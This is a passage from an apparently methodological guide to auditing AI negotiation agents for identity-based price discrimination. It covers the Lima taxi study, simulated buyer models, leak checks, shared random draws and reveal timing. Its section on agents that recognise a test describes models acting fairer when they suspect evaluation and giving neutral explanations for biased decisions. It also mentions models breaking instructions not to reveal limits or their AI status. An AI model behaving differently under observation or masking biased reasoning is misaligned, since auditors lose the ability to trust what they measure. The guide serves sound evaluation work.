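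Unlike the hiring managers, who did not write the letters, the agent wrote half of the transcript, which matters for blame. If it asks Jamal for more in round five only because he gave in after unfair treatment in round two, an auditor can call the round-five difference systemic, but the same agent is responsible for the treatment in both rounds. "Systemic" in the usual sense fits better when someone else caused the harm, for example when other sellers gave Jamal poor ratings that the agent now reads. Bohren and colleagues let the researcher choose which earlier decisions to count. An audit of one agent should count at least all of that agent's own decisions, including those from earlier deals in a series.

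People may also change their behavior because they expect discrimination. In an experiment from an earlier version of the paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) randomly divided participants into two groups and had them choose how much effort to put into work for two companies. One company paid one of the groups less for the same effort. Participants who expected this worked less, and so they also earned less from the other company, which treated both groups alike. Similarly, a buyer used to bad treatment elsewhere might open with a higher bid and so pay more, even to an agent that treats all buyers alike. Swapping names on a buyer model that does not know its name cannot detect this effect. Detecting it would require real people, or evidence about how they bargain.

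### Dislike, inference and strategy

An agent could charge Jamal an extra $31 for several reasons, some more objectionable than others. Economists distinguish *taste-based discrimination*, in which a seller dislikes dealing with a group and will give up profit to avoid it, from *statistical discrimination*, in which the seller uses the group to guess what a buyer will pay. The distinction can apply to an AI agent without feelings, because it depends on whether the agent treats a group worse even when doing so does not help its owner.

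Castillo and colleagues designed the Lima taxi experiment to separate these explanations. Taxis in Lima have no meters, so passengers agree on the fare through the window. The researchers trained six men and six women to ask the fare and then repeat a fixed low offer of 3 to 6 soles. The men and women were matched in age, height and appearance and dressed alike. In 1,090 negotiations, the drivers, who were all men, quoted male passengers higher first prices than female passengers and turned the men away more often.

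Drivers might have thought men would pay more for a ride. They might also have preferred female passengers, or resented hard bargaining more from men. To find out which, the researchers used the fact that a second taxi often waits behind the first in case the negotiation fails. In 488 further trials, the passenger asked the first driver for a price, then shook their head and stepped back in view of the second driver. Turning down a taxi suggests the passenger is not willing to pay much. If the drivers were guessing what passengers would pay, this signal should shrink the gap between men and women, whereas a gap caused by dislike of male passengers should persist.

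| Taxi | Extra first price for men | Men turned away | Women turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.22 soles | 68.5% | 55.3% |
| First taxi in the signal experiment | 0.30 soles | – | – |
| Second taxi, after the signal | 0.01 soles | 61.5% | 59.7% |

The gap disappeared at the second taxi because men got lower prices there than at the first, while women got about the same. This pattern fits the idea that drivers had overestimated what these men would pay.

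Another possible explanation is that drivers who stop first dislike male passengers and those who wait in second place do not. Castillo and colleagues tested this using the time of day. At eight in the morning, men and women are both hurrying to work, so a passenger's sex should be a poor guide to what they will pay. If dislike were the cause, the gap should be largest at that hour, because a driver who turns a man away can easily find someone else. Instead, the gap in first prices was 0.11 soles at eight and 0.35 at ten. But when the researchers compared rush hour with later hours on commuter routes, the change was statistically significant under only one of their three definitions of a commuter route. The evidence that drivers use a passenger's sex to infer what they will pay is good, but less conclusive than the paper makes it sound.

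An auditor can copy this design. The buyer could mention, under both names, that he has just turned down a similar laptop at $700. If the gap between Greg and Jamal disappears, the agent was probably inferring each buyer's price limit from his name. If the gap remains, it could reflect dislike, but the agent may also have failed to use the information. The models that Cosentino and colleagues tested inferred what the other side wanted but made little use of it.

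Lei (2026), in *PrefBench*, gives another reason not to assume that AI sellers make shrewd guesses. Language models sold car options to simulated buyers over up to five rounds. The models saw each buyer's age and income bracket but not what the buyer would pay, which the simulator derived partly from that profile. They closed more than 99% of deals, but the best model made an average profit of $6,749, barely more than a random baseline ($6,572) and less than half of what a simple concession rule earned ($14,774). Lei did not test whether the models charged different groups different prices, but a seller this bad at making money could easily charge one group more without a sound commercial reason.

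In an experiment, the auditor can also check whether the agent's guess is right. If Greg and Jamal both have a limit of $1,000, an agent that expects Jamal to pay more is wrong about these two buyers. It might still be right about real buyers on average, but only data from a real market could show that.

Even an accurate guess about a group can be unfair to someone in it. A man in Lima who could not afford a higher fare was still more likely to be left at the roadside because of what drivers believed about other men. The owner of an AI agent has a reason to correct discrimination that comes from dislike, but may profit from accurate guesses and so have no reason to correct them. Whether such guesses are acceptable depends on the setting and the characteristic they are based on.

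The case is different when the agent learns that the counterpart runs on the same model, because this can be legitimate strategic information. If the agent knows that its own model tends to split the difference, it can predict that the buyer will too, and so it can open higher, as a human negotiator would use knowledge of an opponent's habits. It would be harder to defend an agent that gave the buyer a discount out of fellow feeling, as Claude perhaps did with the ping-pong balls, because the owner would pay for it and buyers using other models would be worse off.

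The Lima design can also help here. The auditor tells the agent, under both model labels, how this buyer usually concedes. If the label was useful only as a clue to the buyer's habits, it should now make little difference. If buyers with the agent's own model label still get a better price, favoritism becomes a more likely explanation.

### Can an auditor swap identity like a label?

Kohler-Hausmann's main objection applies to every comparison in this section. Audits are meant to change a person's race and keep everything else about the person the same. She argues that this misunderstands race, which she sees as a system of social meanings built up through slavery, segregation and immigration law, among other things. On her view, race affects how people interpret everything else about a person, so nothing stays the same when it changes. For example, an employer may read the same high-school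 diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé, knowing that the state has neglected many Black schools.

The objection is especially relevant to scripted bargaining, because a fixed script keeps the buyer's words the same but cannot ensure that the agent interprets them the same way. The agent may take "I can't go above $700" as a fact about the budget from one buyer and as a bluff from another. Castillo and colleagues considered this possibility in Lima, where drivers might have found the same stubborn offer more offensive from a man.

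Kohler-Hausmann calls audits important and valuable, but thinks they depend on a moral judgment that people with the same credentials ought to be treated alike whatever their race. In her example for sex, a man and a woman apply for a job with the same résumé and in the same skirt. If the employer prefers the woman, the experiment alone doesn't settle whether this is discrimination, because that depends on what we think employers may fairly expect men and women to wear.

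The usual reply is that an audit tests how a decision-maker responds to a cue and does not need to change anyone's race. Kohler-Hausmann attributes the best-developed version to the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin, who treat the decision-maker's perception of race as what the experiment changes. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, instead describes audits as changing a signal of race. A name on a résumé signals race because employers associate it with one, and the experiment can use this association without assuming that race is biological or separable from the rest of a person's life. He accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race takes social and moral judgment.

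This reply works better for an AI agent than for a human employer, because the auditor has all the text the agent received and can change a single word of it. "The agent charged $12 more when the same messages came from Jamal" is a well-defined causal claim. Calling the $12 racial discrimination requires a further inference, because a name can suggest more than race. When Morla and colleagues checked what the names in their benchmark suggested, the intended race was almost always clear, but the names also suggested a social class associated with that race. They therefore describe any disparity as a response to everything the name suggests.

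*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that talking about perception does not avoid the original problem. Perceiving someone as Black may already involve assumptions about their income or criminal record, so a researcher who holds income constant to remove a distortion might instead remove part of the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers who test for discrimination to say what they think race involves and which differences in treatment they consider unjust.

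This affects how much the auditor says about the buyers. Suppose the agent asks Jamal for proof of funds because it assumes he is poor, but stops asking when both buyers mention that they are dentists. Someone who thinks of class as separate from race would say that the test without jobs was misleading and the test with jobs is cleaner. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would want to know why the agent assumed Jamal was poor. The auditor can run both versions and report that the agent asks Jamal for proof unless he mentions his job, and never asks Greg.

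## Building a simulated counterpart

Every comparison in the previous section needs a buyer for the agent to bargain with, and simulating one costs far less than hiring people. The buyer can be a fixed script, a formula that calculates each bid, or a second language model. An auditor can also use a formula to set the price and a language model to write the message that states it.

| Buyer | Control | Realism | Cost |
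|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Same words and bids every time | Low, because it cannot answer questions | Writing time only |
| Formula | A known rule for every bid, acceptance and exit | Fair on price, low on conversation | A little programming |
| Formula, with a model for the wording | A known rule for prices, but the wording varies | Fair on price, better on conversation | One extra model call per turn |
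| Language model | Only the instructions and the price limit stay the same | Natural conversation, sometimes odd bargaining | One extra model call per turn, plus checks on how it bargains |

A simulated buyer that follows a formula is a sensible start for most audits. The auditor can then repeat part of the sample with a language model as the buyer to see whether the result changes when the buyer replies in conversation.

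### A concession rule for the laptop buyer

A formula needs an opening bid, a way to raise it, and rules for accepting and leaving. For the laptop buyer, whose limit is $1,000, a short version is:

- opening bid = $620
- next bid = last bid + 0.10 × ($1,000 − last bid)
- accept if the agent's price is no higher than the next bid
- leave after ten bids without a deal

This buyer bids $620, $658, $692, $723, $751, $776, $798 and so on. Suppose the agent opens at $980 and each round closes 10% of the remaining distance to $600 for Greg and 8% for Jamal. It accepts any bid at least as good as its own next offer. Greg ends up paying $798 and Jamal $812. The bids depend only on the round, so both buyers make the same bids until the talks end, and the $14 gap is a fixed-script effect.

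A buyer who reacts to the agent's offers can hide the same bias. Suppose the buyer instead raises the bid by the same amount the agent just lowered its price. Greg still pays $798, but Jamal now pays $795, because he answers small concessions with small raises. The agent concedes as slowly to Jamal as before, but the bias now shows only in the longer negotiation. An auditor who uses a matching rule should therefore record the agent's concession in each round as well as the final price.

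*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) develops a fuller version of such a rule for TERMS-Bench, a test of how well language models bargain over a price. Each simulated counterpart has a private price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. In each round, it moves some share of the way from its last price to its limit. The share depends on its urgency, its stance and how much the tested model has just conceded. The program adds random noise but never lets the price pass the limit or reverse an earlier concession. The counterpart is more likely to accept when the offer is good and when the deadline is near. After the formula sets the move, GPT-5.2 puts it into words but cannot change it.

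The counterpart's wording still affects the outcome. In some versions of TERMS-Bench, its messages give real clues to its stance, and in others those clues are muted. All 13 language models took a smaller share of the surplus when the clues were present, with drops of 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure also disrupted their bargaining. On the laptop, differences of that size would be about $4 to $25, so a buyer who merely sounded friendlier as Greg than as Jamal could produce much of a typical gap.

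Removing the words altogether can also change the outcome. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* restricted its supply-contract negotiations to numerical offers, and the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when both sides were copies of GPT-5-mini. An auditor who wants a tightly controlled test should write the messages once and reuse them under both names.

### Keeping the identity from the buyer model

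If the buyer model's prompt indicates that it is playing a woman or a migrant, as may have happened in Khaki and Choi's experiment, the audit partly measures the buyer model's own stereotypes.

Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, measured this kind of contamination in arguments between models. They gave two agents conflicting answers to a science question, or opposite sides of a debate, and wrote the opening statements in advance. One agent had a gender or racial persona and the other had none. When the agent without a persona decided whether to change its mind, it gave way 6.7 percentage points more often on average to the most persuasive persona than to the least persuasive, although the arguments were the same. When the agent with the persona decided, the rate at which it held its position varied by 4.7 points between personas.

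The 6.7 points correspond to the effect an identity-swap audit is meant to measure, and the 4.7 points are a confound of nearly the same size. Personas of men and White people tended to be less persuasive and less insistent. If this carried over to the laptop sale, a White male buyer would pay more partly because the seller found him less persuasive and partly because the buyer model gave in sooner, and the audit would attribute both effects to the seller. Li and colleagues did not test bargaining over money, and their models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) are old.

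Games with money also show signs of the problem. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. One model, given only the players' names and the titles "Mr." and "Ms.", predicted that men would accept unfair offers from women more often than women would accept them from men. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), sellers with a "competitive" persona won 65% of their games at an average price of $55.96, while "altruistic" sellers won 15% at $43.63. Those personas described character and not identity, but a model that associates a group with one of these traits could show that trait when simulating a member of the group. *SAGE* (2025), which presents a user-simulation tool, warns that simulators given minority-group attributes may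 produce stereotyped behavior.

The contamination could extend to what the buyer or job applicant asks for. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) compared the salaries and employment terms that four models recommended to otherwise equal women and men, and concluded that the advice reinforces those roles. A model playing a female applicant might follow its own advice and request different terms than it would as a male applicant, starting with its first message.

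The remedy is to keep the identity from the buyer model and add the cue only to what the audited agent reads. A small program between the two models can do this:

1. The auditor gives the buyer model its price limit and instructions, and has it sign as BUYER_NAME. The instructions contain nothing else about who the buyer is.
2. Before a message reaches the audited agent, the program replaces BUYER_NAME with Greg or Jamal.
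3. Before a reply reaches the buyer model, the program changes the name back and removes titles such as "sir".
4. The program saves both versions of every message, so that the auditor can later see exactly what each side read.

Some of the agent's replies will still reveal the identity to the buyer model. If the agent compliments Jamal on his English, passing on the remark gives the buyer model information about Jamal, but deleting it removes part of the treatment that the audit is meant to measure. The auditor can flag these episodes and run them with and without the remark.

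The program cannot hide a cue that lies in the buyer's own language. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash bargain in English or Korean. Both sides used the same language, and the researchers translated the instructions too, so a difference in results between the languages could come from either party. In an audit of dialect, the buyer model can write in standard English, and a separate model can reword each message into the dialect before the seller sees it. The auditors must then check that the rewording has not made an offer ruder or less definite.

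### Checking for leaks

The text that reaches the buyer model before the audited agent's first reply should be identical under both names. The auditor can check this by comparing the saved files character by character, and any difference means the identity has leaked to the buyer model.

Later leaks are harder to find because real conversations diverge. To look for them, the auditor replaces the audited agent with a scripted seller and runs complete sales under both names, Greg and Jamal. The seller addresses the buyer by name, as a real agent would, but makes the same offers to everyone, so any difference in the buyer's bids beyond chance must come from the setup.

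The check needs many runs. If the buyer's third bid has a standard deviation of $30, then 200 runs per name give a 95% margin of error of about $6 on the difference. That is half of the $12 fixed-script gap in the earlier example, so the check could find no significant difference and still miss a serious leak. Reducing the margin to $2 takes about 1,700 runs per name. With a scripted seller, each run takes little compute, and the auditor can stop it after the third bid.

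### Reusing scenarios and random draws

Laptop sales vary for many reasons besides the buyer's name. If Greg happens to get more of the easy sellers, he will look favored. The auditor can prevent this by writing a set of scenarios, each with its own item, listing price and reservation prices, and running every scenario under every name.

This also makes the comparison more precise. If σ is the standard deviation of the final price and ρ is the correlation between Greg's and Jamal's prices in the same scenario, then

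variance of the difference = 2σ² × (1 − ρ)

Suppose σ is $60. With unrelated scenarios, the difference between one Greg sale and one Jamal sale has a standard deviation of $85. With shared scenarios and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls to $38, so the audit needs a fifth as many sales for the same precision.

If the counterpart follows a formula with random noise, the auditor can also reuse the same random numbers each time a negotiation is repeated. TERMS-Bench is a good example. Zhang and colleagues created 1,800 negotiations and gave the same set to every language model they tested, keeping each negotiation's reservation prices, counterpart stance and urgency, opening mover and sequence of random numbers fixed. An identity audit would also keep the model fixed and repeat each negotiation under each name.

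The auditor should draw the noise for all ten rounds beforehand and store it by round. If the program draws random numbers as it goes, an extra message in Jamal's conversation can use up a number, and the two buyers then get different noise in later rounds.

Shared draws cannot remove the randomness inside the audited agent, which the auditor usually does not control. Zhang and colleagues set the models to their least random setting and ran each negotiation once. One run is enough to rank models whose shares of the surplus range from 19% to 69%, but detecting an identity gap of a few percent takes repeated runs of each scenario. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* ran each of its 12 Craigslist scenarios three times in all 12 combinations of language, buyer persona and seller urgency, for 432 negotiations.

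TERMS-Bench also includes simple rule-based sellers and buyers that close 1%, 10% or 30% of the distance to their limit with each offer. An auditor can put one in the audited agent's place to see what results the test gives when the bargaining is unbiased. The auditor can also give it a known bias, such as closing 8% of the distance for Jamal and 10% for Greg, to check that the test detects the difference.

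### Balancing roles, first movers and instructions

Running every scenario under both names prevents differences between scenarios from creating a false gap between the names. But if the audited agent always sells and always opens, the result applies only to negotiations where it does both. TERMS-Bench has each model buy and sell equally often, and open half of its negotiations in each role.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* shows how much these choices can affect the division. It covers 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment. The main experiment combined two types of buyer demand, two possible first movers and four settings for patience, with 15 repetitions for each of nine models. Each party's patience was a number in the instructions, visible to both sides. At 0.9, a deal lost 10% of its value to that party with each round of delay, and at 0.4 it lost 60%.

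The patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain, and the model's capability, the buyer's type and who moved first accounted for the other 10%. When leading models from different companies bargained, swapping their roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. On the laptop that would be $28 to $72, compared with the $31 gap between Greg and Jamal in the reactive runs.

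One line of instructions can therefore affect the outcome more than the bias an auditor is looking for. If Jamal's version says he needs the laptop by Friday, Greg's must say so too. Testing several levels of urgency is also useful, since an agent might treat both buyers fairly when they have time and exploit only one when they don't.

The small role of the first mover can be consistent with Cosentino and colleagues' finding that opening offers largely determined the final agreement, because who speaks first is a separate matter from how high the first price is. The supply-chain negotiators also knew the production cost and retail price, which they could use to judge an offer. An auditor should balance who moves first and, in at least part of the sample, fix the opening price so that differences in later concessions become visible.

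### Buyers that do not bargain like people

A neutral, well-controlled buyer model can still behave unlike any real buyer, because developers train language models to be helpful, which prepares them poorly for haggling. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, describe simulated users as cooperating too readily and rarely getting frustrated, and argue that instructions to play a role do not overcome this. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes the user's side of a conversation from the assistant's. Strengthening this pattern made the simulated users more realistic, but it could also exaggerate their behavior and override their individual profiles.

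In *LLM Rationalis?*, human buyers and sellers opened near the middle of the range between their limits, at about $230,000. Every model buyer opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept. Some model sellers revealed their limits early, although their instructions forbade it. If a simulated laptop buyer announces that she can pay up to $1,000, the rest of the episode shows only how the agent treats a buyer whose limit it knows.

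The choice of buyer model also changes the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied a customer-service agent that handles retail orders. The agent completed 67.0% of its tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. They also predicted the agent's performance less accurately for speakers of African American English than for speakers of Standard American English. The study did not cover negotiations, but its results suggest that a single polite buyer model may represent a buyer named Greg better than one named Jamal. An auditor should use at least two buyer models and, where possible, compare them with people.

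Andric (2026) reports the most striking failure. *Diversity Without Fidelity* distinguishes a *solver*, which looks for the best move, from a *sampler*, which reproduces the range of what people might plausibly do. A simulated counterpart has to be a sampler. Andric had five agents negotiate a regulation over as many as 15 turns, after which an authority would decide any unresolved issues. Each agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave.

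Without a structured notebook, the agents failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. Switching on the models' reasoning modes, which let them think privately before answering, did not help. GPT-5.2 made a counterproposal on every turn of every run. In a scenario about electricity rationing, DeepSeek V3.2 softened its position in 93% of runs and never followed the same path twice, yet all 15 runs ended without agreement. An auditor who checked only that the conversations were varied would have missed this failure.

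When the agents kept notes on concessions and open issues, they agreed in 141 of 180 runs. Giving them a ready-made summary instead changed nothing. Scripted agents that conceded as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 runs, so a few lines of code worked better for this purpose than a reasoning model. Agents that conceded only after someone else had done so never agreed.

The laptop sale is a much simpler game, and the danger there is instead that the simulated buyer settles too readily. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 98.9% of the two-party talks ended in a deal. If the buyer always settles, an audit cannot detect whether the agent makes one group more likely to walk away.

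Andric therefore recommends checking how negotiations end and rejecting a simulator that almost always or almost never reaches a deal. If 50 trial laptop sales all end in a deal, the 95% lower bound on the deal rate is about 93%. A rate that high would be implausible for Lima's taxis, where 29% of ordinary negotiations failed, but perhaps reasonable for an experiment in which both sides know they can gain. The auditor needs a reference deal rate from a similar market. A simulator can pass this check and still be unrealistic, and Andric had no matching human negotiations to compare with.

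### Agents that recognize a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may treat buyers more equally than it would in a real sale. Bare prompts may encourage this, and they can also hide bias for other reasons.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen job applicants and warned them against discrimination. In a simple version of the task, the models showed little bias. When Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Where there was bias, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men, so an auditor should test for bias in both directions, not only the one familiar from human employers.

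Karvonen and Marks did not examine whether the models recognized the simple version as a test. The extra detail may instead have changed the decision, since a stricter standard leaves more candidates near the borderline. Either way, a laptop audit with no listing, location or small talk could miss bias that appears in a real marketplace. Reading the agent's reasoning might not reveal that bias either, because their models gave neutral-sounding explanations for biased decisions.

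A reminder about fairness can change an agent's behavior. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one language model but were labeled with the names of different ones. The agents gave higher scores to answers labeled with more capable models. When asked to rate fairly, Anthropic's Claude Code stopped favoring those answers, but OpenAI's Codex did not. An agent that guesses it is in a discrimination audit might behave as if it had been told to be fair.

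An agent can become more likely to guess that it is being tested as a session goes on. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), researchers put a series of questions to AI characters within one conversation. A character designed to be skeptical remarked that it was in a "lightning round" and later speculated that someone was testing whether its advice changed between scenarios. Each question ran only once per character, so this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it is still a good reason to start every laptop sale in a fresh conversation, unless the audit concerns a series of sales.

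The skeptical character was also the most vocal about being tested, and the researchers recommend measuring recognition separately for each configuration, which in an identity audit means for each name. Greg and Jamal would be poor choices because both names appear in the title of Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study, which is almost certainly in the training data of large language models. If the agent associates "Jamal" but not "Greg" with discrimination research, it may take extra care to be fair only with Jamal.

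*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two ways to check whether a model can recognize a test. Researchers can show it one transcript from a test and one from real use, in random order, and ask which is the test. They can also load a finished transcript and ask the model whether it came from a test. For the laptop agent, the auditor should ask a copy of the agent the second question after the sale, so that the question cannot affect the bargaining. The auditor should also ask the copy about real sales, because if it labels 60% of the simulated sales as tests and 60% of the real ones too, its answers do not distinguish between them.

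Both methods prompt the model to think about testing, so it may detect more when asked than it did while bargaining. The auditor should also search the agent's messages, and its reasoning where available, for unprompted remarks about tests or simulations.

The auditor can check more directly by varying how realistic the sale looks. Some scenarios use a bare prompt, some use a full marketplace listing and ordinary chat, and some include an explicit notice that the sale is a test. If the gap between the buyers shrinks with the notice, the agent behaves differently under observation, and even the realistic version may understate the bias.

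The auditor should report the gap for all sales, including those in which the agent voiced suspicion of a test, along with how often the agent suspected a test under each name. If Jamal's name made the agent suspicious, discarding the suspicious sales would remove more of his than of Greg's, and the remaining ones would no longer be comparable.

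## Stating, revealing or implying who the counterpart is

An auditor can state the buyer's identity in the laptop agent's instructions before the first message, or have the buyer mention it in round five, when the agent has already come down by more than $150. The auditor can also leave the agent to guess it from a dialect, a hobby or a style of writing. Stating the identity tests how the agent uses it. An indirect cue also tests whether the agent detects it, so a small price gap can mean either that the agent is fair or that it didn't detect the cue.

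### Identity stated at the start

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used the simplest method, identifying the counterpart in a sentence of the instructions. Its models played a repeated public goods game, a standard experiment on cooperation. The game involves no haggling, but as in bargaining, one player can gain at the other's expense.

Two language models played 20 rounds. In each round, each model received 10 points and put between 0 and 10 of them into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. A model that contributed C points, when the two together contributed T, earned

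points in the round = (10 − C) + (1.6 × T) / 2

A model therefore loses 0.2 points for each point it contributes, and the other model gains 0.8. Each model earns 10 points a round if both keep everything and 16 if both contribute everything.

Long and Teplica told both models either that the opponent was "another AI agent" or that it was the same model as themselves. The second statement was false, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3 235B. They also told each model to put collective welfare first or to maximize its own points, or gave it neither instruction, which made nine combinations per pair of models. For each combination, the models played 100 games under each statement about the opponent. Long and Teplica ran this design twice, as Study 1 and Study 2, with 3,600 games in each.

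The table shows the change in points contributed per round when the models believed they were playing themselves. It covers the games in which both models had the same kind of instruction.

| Model | Collective, Study 1 | Collective, Study 2 | Neutral, Study 1 | Neutral, Study 2 | Selfish, Study 1 | Selfish, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
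| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.18 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.17 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

Across all 36 cases (four models with nine combinations each), the average size of the change fell from 1.8 points in Study 1 to 0.4 in Study 2, and the largest change fell from 4.2 points to 1.3. The effect shrank in 32 of the 36 cases, and for some models it also changed direction.

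The researchers changed three things between the studies. In Study 1, they repeated the rules and the opponent's identity before every round and asked the models to explain their reasoning before contributing. In Study 2, they reworded the instructions, stated the identity only once and asked only for a number. Any of these changes could have shrunk the effect. The reminders are a plausible cause, since Sonnet 4's responses sometimes mentioned them in games that named the opponent, and one response included a complaint about the "SEVENTH reminder". Isolating the cause would require eight versions of the game, one for each combination of old or new wording, repeated reminders or none, and reasoning or none.

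Study 1 may also contain an error. The paper's main text shows the selfish instruction in the prompts both with and without the name, but the appendix omits it from the Study 1 prompt with the name. If the models received the appendix version, only those not given a name were told to be selfish, so the others would contribute more whatever the opponent's name. The results fit this explanation, since models in the selfish condition gave two to three points more when the opponent had their own name in Study 1, but hardly any more in Study 2, where both prompts contain the instruction. The drops under collective instructions don't have this problem, so the name probably did matter in Study 1, but the selfish condition needs to be rerun.

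Long and Teplica compared a name with no name, so perhaps any model's name would have had the same effect. To rule this out, an auditor testing for favoritism should also compare the name with that of a different model of similar standing.

Both players also received the name, so after the first round a model could change its contributions because of the name or because its opponent was playing differently. This is another reason to show the cue only to the audited agent. Only the first round isolates the effect of the name, and the first-round gap in Study 1 was two to three points for every model except Llama 4.

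In a third experiment, four copies of the same model actually played each other. With collective instructions, Sonnet 4 contributed up to almost 2.5 points more per round when told it was playing itself, whereas in the two-player games it had contributed less. The direction of a self-label effect in one game therefore doesn't reliably predict its direction in another game, and is even less reliable for predicting its direction in a laptop sale.

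For that sale, the auditor could add one sentence to the agent's instructions, always in the same place, stating which model the buyer's assistant runs on. The sentence would name the agent's own model in some runs and a comparable one in others, and the auditor would word it in perhaps five ways to check that the phrasing doesn't affect the result. A difference in results between the two labels would still not prove favoritism, because an agent can have legitimate strategic reasons to use information about its counterpart's model.

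### Revealing identity partway through

Buyers on a marketplace often give their names only when they arrange the pickup. This late timing is useful to an auditor because the agent has already bargained for several rounds without knowing who the buyer is, and the auditor can continue that same conversation under different names. The steps are:

1. Before the negotiation starts, the auditor draws a round k at random, say between 1 and 8.
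2. The agent and the buyer bargain to the end of round k with no identity cue.
3. The auditor forks the conversation, copying everything the agent has in memory, and adds a note to each copy. One note gives the name Greg, another gives the name Jamal, and a third of equal length says something irrelevant.
4. Each copy continues to a deal or a breakdown, several times over.
5. The auditor compares the agent's concessions after round k.

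The notes might be "I'm Jamal, by the way", "I'm Greg, by the way" and "It's raining, by the way". Any friendly aside could soften or distract the agent, so the note about rain serves as a placebo to measure that effect. It also shows whether the agent treats Jamal worse than an unnamed buyer or treats Greg better, which comparing only Greg and Jamal cannot show.

Suppose the agent has closed 10% of the remaining distance to $600 in each round and is asking $824 after round five. It continues at 10% for Greg and for the buyer who mentioned the rain, but slows to 8% for Jamal. Three rounds later it is asking Greg for $764 and Jamal for $775. The gap is $11, compared with $31 when the agent knew the names from the start. The agent is equally biased in both cases, but here it had less money left to concede and fewer rounds in which to concede it.

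To compare early and late reveals fairly, the auditor can measure concessions as a share of what was left:

share conceded after the reveal = (price at the fork − later price) / (price at the fork − seller's reservation price)

Over the three rounds, the agent concedes 27% of the remaining distance when negotiating with Greg and 22% when negotiating with Jamal. The auditor should count the same number of rounds after each reveal, because these shares also grow with time.

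Drawing the reveal round k at random keeps the timing from depending on how the talks are going. If a buyer model could choose when to give its name, it might do so when the agent became stubborn, and the stubbornness would then look like a reaction to the name. Some negotiations will end before round k. Leaving them out does not bias the comparison between Greg and Jamal, since the agent had seen neither name, but it does limit the result to negotiations that last that long. It would also distort a comparison between reveals in rounds two and seven, because only long negotiations reach round seven. The remedy is to use only negotiations that reach round seven and fork each one at both rounds.

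A fork also avoids the replay's main weakness, because the history before it belongs to neither buyer. However, it cannot show whether Jamal's sale would have gone differently if the agent had known his name from the first message.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) applies a similar design to a different kind of information. AI agents bargained on a user's behalf against a counterpart that followed fixed rules, and the researchers reran the same scenarios with one added sentence that disclosed something private. In pairs where both versions ended in a deal and the agent had not already disclosed the information, the sentence lowered normalized surplus by 0.30 to 0.32, which would be at least $120 on the laptop. Across all pairs, the drop was smaller, at 0.12 to 0.21, because the agent had disclosed the information unprompted in up to 42% of the ordinary runs.

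The same dilution would occur in an identity audit if the buyer's identity leaked before round k. This is most likely when the cue is that the buyer is an AI. *RealityTest* (2026) examined whether language models disclose that they are AI. After 20 turns, the same model might do so much more often than at the start, much less often or equally often, depending on the subject of the conversation. Models directly instructed not to reveal it still did so 3% to 27% of the time. An auditor who plans a reveal in round five therefore cannot rely on the buyer model to conceal its identity until then. It is safer to have a program scan each message for disclosures and replace them with a neutral line, and to check the text before every fork.

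An auditor can't copy some conversations, for example when the audited agent runs on a company's website and keeps its own records. The auditor can still run separate negotiations and randomize when each one reveals the counterpart's identity. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) did this with people in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigning more than 6,200 customers to highly structured sales calls from chatbots or human workers. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, some customers never learned that the caller was a chatbot, while others learned it at the start of the conversation, after the conversation, or after they had bought something.

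Telling customers before the conversation that the seller was a chatbot reduced purchases by more than 79.7% and made the calls much shorter. Chatbots that did not disclose this sold as much as proficient workers, so the drop came from customers' beliefs about the seller rather than the chatbot's sales ability. Later disclosure had a smaller effect. Some of that difference is inevitable, because a customer who learns late has already heard the offer and has less left to decide.

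Here people were judging a machine, and the outcome was a purchase rather than a negotiated price. But the design includes a useful check, because customers who learn about the machine only after deciding whether to buy should buy as often as those who never learn. An auditor who cannot fork conversations can similarly reveal some buyers' names only after the deal. If Jamal has still paid more than Greg, either something is wrong with the experiment or the difference is due to chance.

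### Beliefs that the agent doesn't report

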